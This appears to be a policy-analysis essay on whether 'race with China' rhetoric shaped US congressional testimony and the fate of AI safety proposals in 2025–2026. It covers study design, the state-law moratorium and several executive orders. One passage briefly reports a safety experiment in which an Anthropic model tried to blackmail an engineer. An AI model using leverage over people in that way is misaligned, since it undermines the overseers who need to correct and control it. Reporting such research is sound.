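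About half of the business comments cited the organisation's own work, but this share was not statistically significantly higher than for other groups. Anthropic's habit of citing its own tests is therefore fairly ordinary. The study measured the sources that comments cited, not their arguments, so it doesn't show how often businesses mentioned China.

Two earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review give reasons to expect both money and party to matter. One found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or lacked peer review. The other found that congressional committees and think tanks on opposite political sides cite largely different research. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides.

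### How to test it properly

A proper study would cover every congressional hearing on AI since 2023, whatever its title. The existing data end too early for this. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, uses records of 760,000 witnesses through 2022, with transcripts only through 2018. Researchers could start from POPVOX's Senate Witness Explorer, which extracts names from official records, but they would have to check it by hand because it contains errors. For example, its page for the Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing gives the number of witnesses as four but lists only three names.

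Two coders would then read each statement separately, with names and employers removed, and decide whether it presented AI policy as a contest with China that America must win. Other coders would record each employer's stake from company accounts, lobbying reports and donor lists. They would not have seen the testimony, because a coder who knew what Huang had asked for might look for a stake that matched it.

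The study should report how often the coders agreed, usually as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, provide a benchmark for coding stakes. For 90 pairs of organisations and policies, two people judged whether the policy would benefit the organisation, harm it, leave it unaffected, or have an uncertain effect. They agreed on 72.2% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When both chose either benefit or harm, they agreed 95.1% of the time. So coders seldom disagree about the direction of a stake, and the harder question is whether an organisation has one at all, as with Allen and CSIS.

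Coder agreement on race framing is hard to measure with kappa, which falls when nearly every statement gets the same label. If both coders found the framing in 90% of statements, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and even 92% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.56.

For the framing hypothesis, the researchers would fit a logistic regression, a model for outcomes that are either yes or no:

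log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × stake + committee + party + year

Here p is the probability that a witness uses race framing, and b measures how much a commercial stake changes it. The other terms account for committees that always talk about China, whether the majority or the minority invited the witness, and the growth of race talk after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. The model should also give each organisation and each hearing its own baseline, as Tran and colleagues did for organisations and sets of comments, because Anthropic and the R Street Institute testify repeatedly. If 80% of witnesses with a stake and 60% of the others used the framing, the odds would be 4 to 1 for the first group and 1.5 to 1 for the second, and b would be about 0.98.

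The ask hypothesis needs a different test, which extends the swap between Huang and Chhabra to all witnesses. Coders would score how each request would affect every employer in the sample. If witnesses' requests follow their employers' commercial stakes, a request should score higher for the witness's own employer than for the others. Requests for faster permits would provide little evidence for the hypothesis, since they would score well for nearly every company.

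Neither test could show whether witnesses use the race framing because they believe it or because they are paid to. To find out, researchers would have to compare the testimony of people who testified both before and after changing jobs, and there may not be many of them.

The required sample depends on how big a difference the researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. Those choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution, and the sum of the two, squared, is 7.85. To tell 80% from 60%, each group needs

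7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 78.5

which rounds up to 79 witnesses. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 82.

The nine hearings with race titles counted earlier had eight company witnesses and 16 others. A study with groups that small would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the same difference. If companies kept supplying a third of the witnesses, it would take about 89 hearings of that size to reach 79 company witnesses.

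Even that sample size is optimistic, because witnesses on the same panel hear the same chairman and influence one another. If each panel had three witnesses, their use of the framing had a within-panel correlation of 0.3, and companies tended to testify on separate panels, as they did at Cruz's hearing, each group would need 1.6 times as many people, or 127. If 95% of company witnesses and 90% of the others used the framing, which is plausible at hearings with race titles, each group would need 432 people even before adjusting for panels. A study would do better to include many hearings on subjects such as teaching and workplace safety, where a witness can easily leave China out.

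## What happened to safety proposals

If race framing changes what Congress does, and not only how witnesses talk, it should affect what happens to safety provisions, meaning legal duties to test, report on, disclose, license or limit AI systems. Critics of the framing say it crowds these provisions out because members focus their attention and votes on beating China. A bill's failure doesn't prove this by itself, because nobody can observe whether the bill would have passed in a Congress that talked less about China. But one can follow the main proposals of 2025 and 2026, see who used the race as an argument against them, and ask what else might explain the result.

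### How crowding out could work

Committees can hold only so many hearings, so a hearing on smuggled chips can take the place of one on chatbots that harm children. If this happens often, members probably hear little about the failures of American AI systems at hearings about the race with China.

Race framing could also make any delay seem harmful, as Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice" describes. Opponents of a safety rule would then argue about lost months and say little about whether the rule works.

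The meaning of "safety" could also shift. Members of Congress might keep promising safe AI but focus on what China might do with its AI instead of what American systems do. A bill to keep Chinese models off government computers would then be treated as a response to AI risk. The Commerce Department moved in this direction in June 2025, when it dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and told it to assess foreign systems as well as American ones.

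Finally, supporters could argue that winning the race requires preempting state AI laws. States have written most of the binding AI rules in the United States, so a ban on state rules with no federal replacement would leave the country with fewer safety provisions. This is the easiest of these effects to check, because the rules already exist.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

In April 2025, Adam Thierer proposed eight steps for beating China to a House subcommittee. The fifth, in the R Street Institute's summary, was a national framework to preempt state and local AI proposals or put a moratorium on them. In mid-May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added such a moratorium to their party's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years, with some exceptions.

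A week later one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing called "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership". Hendrix (2025) published the transcript in *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*. The chairman, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, warned that heavy-handed rules risked giving up American leadership to China, "which is close on our heels". Thierer, testifying again, quoted the full committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, who had said that the key to winning "the battle against China" was not to regulate as Europe or California does. By this reasoning, a California consumer protection law helps China. In the opening statements, Kim Schrier, a Democrat from Washington, read a statement for the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, that called the ban a "giant gift to Big Tech".

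China was only part of the case for the ban. Supporters talked at least as much about the "patchwork" of more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators had introduced since January, with different definitions and penalties that a start-up would struggle to follow. That argument doesn't depend on China. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce spent most of his opening statement on Europe, and his figures on China made the situation look less urgent. Private AI investment in America was 12 times China's in 2024, and American developers had produced 40 leading models to China's 15. America built this lead while states were free to pass their own AI laws. Most of those laws were new, however, so the figures don't show how fifty sets of rules would eventually affect developers.

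Opponents of the ban accepted that the United States was in a race with China but disputed what the race required. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told members that it had to deliver victories to the American people first. She pointed out that about half of the states' proposals concerned deepfakes. Laws against faked videos seem unlikely to slow the training of a better model than DeepSeek's. In his statement, Pallone accused the administration of cutting the resources that help American firms compete with China.

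Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave a reason for the ban unrelated to China. He said it would push everyone to negotiate a federal law. Nobody wanted it to last ten years, he added, and he would love it to last "months, not years". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought it would instead remove the pressure to act.

The House passed the budget bill the next morning by 215 to 214. The bill also contained the president's tax cuts, so the vote shows very little about how many representatives wanted to stop state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said two weeks later that she hadn't known the bill contained the ban and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat it.

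### Speed against safety, six days before the Senate vote

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on June 25, while senators were still bargaining over the ban. Two members from Illinois used China to argue opposite sides on state law. Darin LaHood, a Republican, suggested that a patchwork of state rules could keep America from winning. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, described a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and praised the Illinois legislature for having just passed a bill against such chatbots. "If we want AI nightmares, we can leave that to the CCP", he said, according to the committee's transcript. The House ban would probably have stopped Illinois from enforcing its chatbot law.

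When LaHood asked him about the moratorium, Mark Beall agreed that 5,000 pieces of state legislation would slow America down against China. But he also said that polls showed the public wanted federal guardrails, and that the best outcome was to have both guardrails and preemption. He compared AI with nuclear power, where he thought lax oversight had led to an accident, which then led to rules so heavy that the country lost the industry. Beall wants America to win the race, and on his argument regulation could help protect its lead, because an accident could delay the country far longer than a test would.

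Dusty Johnson, the South Dakota Republican, made the opposing case most plainly. He recalled that Beall had called AI the most important national security challenge of the time and that Mahnken had warned against losing momentum. "It seems to me that safety and speed are conflicting values", he said. After Clark's answer about seat belts and airbags, Johnson said he wanted to believe him, but that resources were scarce and the country needed urgency about winning. Mahnken sided with Johnson and said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. No one challenged this, though China's internet regulator checks models before release, as Alvin Graylin has described.

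This exchange did make delay look like a disadvantage, much as Abiri describes. Johnson and his witnesses weighed safety in general against speed in general. They didn't discuss a particular test or how long it would take, so a member couldn't learn how much delay a given rule would cause. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* then gave a more lopsided version of the exchange. It quoted the question Johnson had asked Clark, left out Clark's answer, and presented Mahnken's reply as if Johnson had asked him.

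At the same hearing, talk of a race still left time for safety. Six of the first twelve members to ask questions raised harms from AI systems or the rules meant to prevent them. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about an experiment in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. After Clark reassured him, Dunn said he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better". A commentator in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That may be generous, but a committee created to study China gave the loss of control over AI more serious attention than many general AI hearings have.

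Even a member who cares about safety can shift its meaning, as Krishnamoorthi did in his questions. His staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting anorexia. Claude refused and DeepSeek complied. He told Clark this was unacceptable because millions of teenagers suffer from eating disorders, then turned to a bill he and the chairman were introducing that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. That bill would not protect teenagers from DeepSeek's app. He also announced a second bill, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe".

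### Ninety-nine to one

A Senate rule limits budget bills to fiscal measures, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned it within about a day. She argued that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting children and artists until it had passed protections of its own. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

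The vote count overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the ban once his deal had collapsed. Still, he couldn't assemble a simple majority in a Senate with 53 Republicans. The ban's supporters had the backing of the technology industry and senior administration officials, and they could make the race argument in its simplest form, but they lost to opponents who raised concerns about children, musicians and states' rights.

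In late September, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Had the Senate kept the House ban, neither state could have enforced its law for a decade. But senators had voted to keep the states' power to regulate, not for AI safety as such, and many of them would have accepted a federal override on better terms.

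Public opinion may have made it easier for members to resist. In a RAND survey from the spring of 2025, 37% of respondents called American leadership in AI "critical", according to Roll Call. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 80% said they were concerned about AI, though the questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll in New Jersey, told Roll Call that talk of a race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he said voters had mostly rejected a similar argument in the war with Iran, that they should accept higher energy prices for the sake of national security.

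### The same request, twice more

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Its title presented the choice as "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication", with California as the opponent.

Cruz still argued, at a summit that month, that America had to put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, Axios reported. The week before, he had introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, he had warned a hearing about giving up AI leadership to China and Russia, so the companies that now benefit from the argument are unlikely to have given it to him for that purpose. Navrina Singh, speaking at the same summit, argued that America's effort would falter if customers didn't trust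 its safety framework. Her company, Credo AI, sells software for governing AI, so there was a commercial interest behind her argument too.

In November, Trump asked Congress to put a single federal standard into the annual defence bill, writing on Truth Social that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders couldn't find the votes. In the same week in early December, negotiators left both preemption and the GAIN AI Act out of the bill, though advocates of each had said it would help America beat China.

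Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he wrote that America was in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify states with onerous laws. Those states could then lose some broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state laws remained in force unless a court ruled otherwise.

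The threat applied unevenly. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI was trying to get rules passed in state legislatures, with the White House's permission despite the order. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that America would lose unless the federal government curbed state regulation. If state rules are acceptable when a leading company helps write them, the objection to them was not only that they slow the country down.

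### An order postponed for twelve days

The case that best fits the crowding-out claim happened at the White House, not in Congress. In April 2026 the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs to warn them about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Officials then drafted an executive order on cybersecurity and AI. One part set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 90 days of access to their most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners.

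Trump called off an order to rein in AI hours before he was due to sign it with technology executives around him on May 21. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

Private accounts partly support what he said in public. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* summarises Politico's reporting that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. White House staff had thought Sacks supported the order. The night before, he had begun to worry that officials might one day make the voluntary review mandatory, an objection to regulation that would apply with or without China.

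Other accounts give less weight to the race:

- A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source dismissed the order as something "doomers" wanted.
- Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) mentioned that several chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony.
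- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies develop AI models, also spoke to Trump beforehand. Musk denied having had any part in the decision.

OpenAI supported the order, so not all of the largest developers wanted it stopped. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) pointed out that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI. It seems likely that Trump already disliked the order, that Sacks gave him a reason to act, and that China was the easiest reason to repeat to reporters.

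On June 2, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the postponed one. Lennett (2026) compared the two in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both were voluntary and ruled out any mandatory licence or approval before release. The main change after the postponement was that the government's period of access fell from 90 days to 30. The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered.

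So race framing can have taken at most twelve days and part of the review window from this proposal. Companies had practical reasons for wanting the shorter window. The Washington Times (2026) reported industry concern that 90 days would delay products or stop developers from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests. The best estimates put Chinese models six to eight months behind. If every developer had used all 90 days and released its model 90 days later as a result, the review would have used up three-eighths to half of that lead. Thirty days would use up an eighth to a sixth. Both assumptions are too pessimistic, since companies could run their own tests and start training the next model during the review. But a calculation like this would have let Trump compare the delay with the benefit of the review, and none of the accounts describes anyone in the White House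 doing it.

The order deals with cyber defence and national security and hardly with AI safety in the wider sense. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Thierer thought it gave the security agencies too much influence over developers. Two days after the signing, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI security. The chairman included the spread of Chinese models into American software among the hearing's subjects, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

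A shift from safety to security doesn't always mean weaker control. That same month, the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, using a law written to keep technology from foreign rivals. The controls were harsher than most of the proposed safety bills. But such a law covers only risks that look like security threats. It would not cover a chatbot that harms a teenager or a system that wrongly denies someone benefits.

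### What Congress drafted in 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who had argued about the ten-year ban a year before, published a draft bill together. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also put existing federal AI programmes into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the override covered state laws on AI development and that the bill required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

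By September, senators were negotiating a stronger text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic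 conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The company with the strongest reputation for safety therefore also wanted limits on the states, but unlike Cruz, it offered federal duties in exchange.

Over sixteen months, proposals to preempt state AI laws came to include stronger safety provisions. In 2025 House Republicans wanted to suspend state laws for ten years and offered nothing in return. By the summer of 2026 the bargain included audits, and by the autumn it included a power to block models. The race framing continued throughout this period, which is evidence that it was not steadily displacing safety provisions. None of the drafts has become law, though, and drafting a provision commits legislators to much less than voting for it.

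Trump kept citing the race with China after several companies had stopped using it to argue against safety measures. The day after Amodei called for slower development in September, Trump said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation without giving details, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. In his 2025 prepared statement to the House, Clark had instead called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement". Trump's allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

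Shortly before Congress left for the election, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. At the start of October, Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In early December 2026, there was still no federal law that required developers to test their most powerful models or that overrode state AI laws.

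### Bills that failed without a race

In late September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that didn't. Testers would look for loss of control as well as misuse by enemies. The bill shows that race framing doesn't stop members of either party from proposing strict rules, even after DeepSeek and amid all the talk about China. It has not become law.

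The same two senators had tried before and failed, so this may not be a case of crowding out. They led the "Oversight of AI" hearings, and in September 2023 they published a framework that included licences for advanced models. Congress passed nothing then either, although Democrats controlled the Senate, Altman had just asked for licences, and President Biden wanted developers to test their systems.

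A bipartisan privacy bill cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 53 to 2 in July 2022 but never reached the floor, largely because California's leaders did not want a federal law to override their stronger one. A second attempt collapsed in 2024. At the May 2025 hearing Trahan said that Republican leaders "killed the bill" once Big Tech began lobbying against it, and Pallone blamed the same pressure. These are Democrats' accounts, and civil rights groups had also turned against the text after its drafters cut protections against discrimination. Companies did sometimes warn that privacy rules would help China, as Zuckerberg had in 2018. But lobbying and the dispute over state law, which are also present in the fight over AI, were enough to stop a popular bill without much use of the China argument.

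Congress can pass a narrow law on AI harms while debating the race. Two days before the May 2025 hearing, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. The House had passed it 409 to 2. The act puts no duty on the companies that train models, which may be part of the reason it passed. Its passage suggests that members resist rules on developers much more than rules on AI harms.

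### How much the framing can explain

Most bills fail, which limits what anyone can infer from a list of failed ones. Suppose Congress considered ten safety bills, each with a 3% chance of becoming law, and race framing cut that chance in half. The probability that none would pass is 74% without the framing and 86% with it, so ten failed bills would hardly help to show whether race framing had an effect, even a very strong one.

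Race framing could affect safety proposals earlier, in decisions about which bills get a hearing or a vote. Senate bills on AI mostly go to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, has said that beating China should come before regulating safety. He can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, and the reason won't appear in any transcript. If race framing holds safety provisions back, it probably does so most at this stage, where a study of testimony would miss it. But Cruz has opposed most regulation on principle since long before AI mattered, so he might well make the same choices if DeepSeek didn't exist.

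The available evidence suggests that the China argument has had a modest effect on the form of safety measures, rather than a large effect on whether they exist. The arguments about delay at the June 2025 hearing resemble those that helped cut the government's access to new models from 90 days to 30. The proposed ban on state laws threatened safety provisions more seriously, but it failed in the Senate and again in the defence bill because both Republicans and Democrats objected.

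From January the Democrats will control both chambers and choose the chairs. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto bills, and members of both parties will still talk about China. If safety bills that sat in committee under Cruz start to get votes while the race talk continues, party control was holding them back more than the race argument was.
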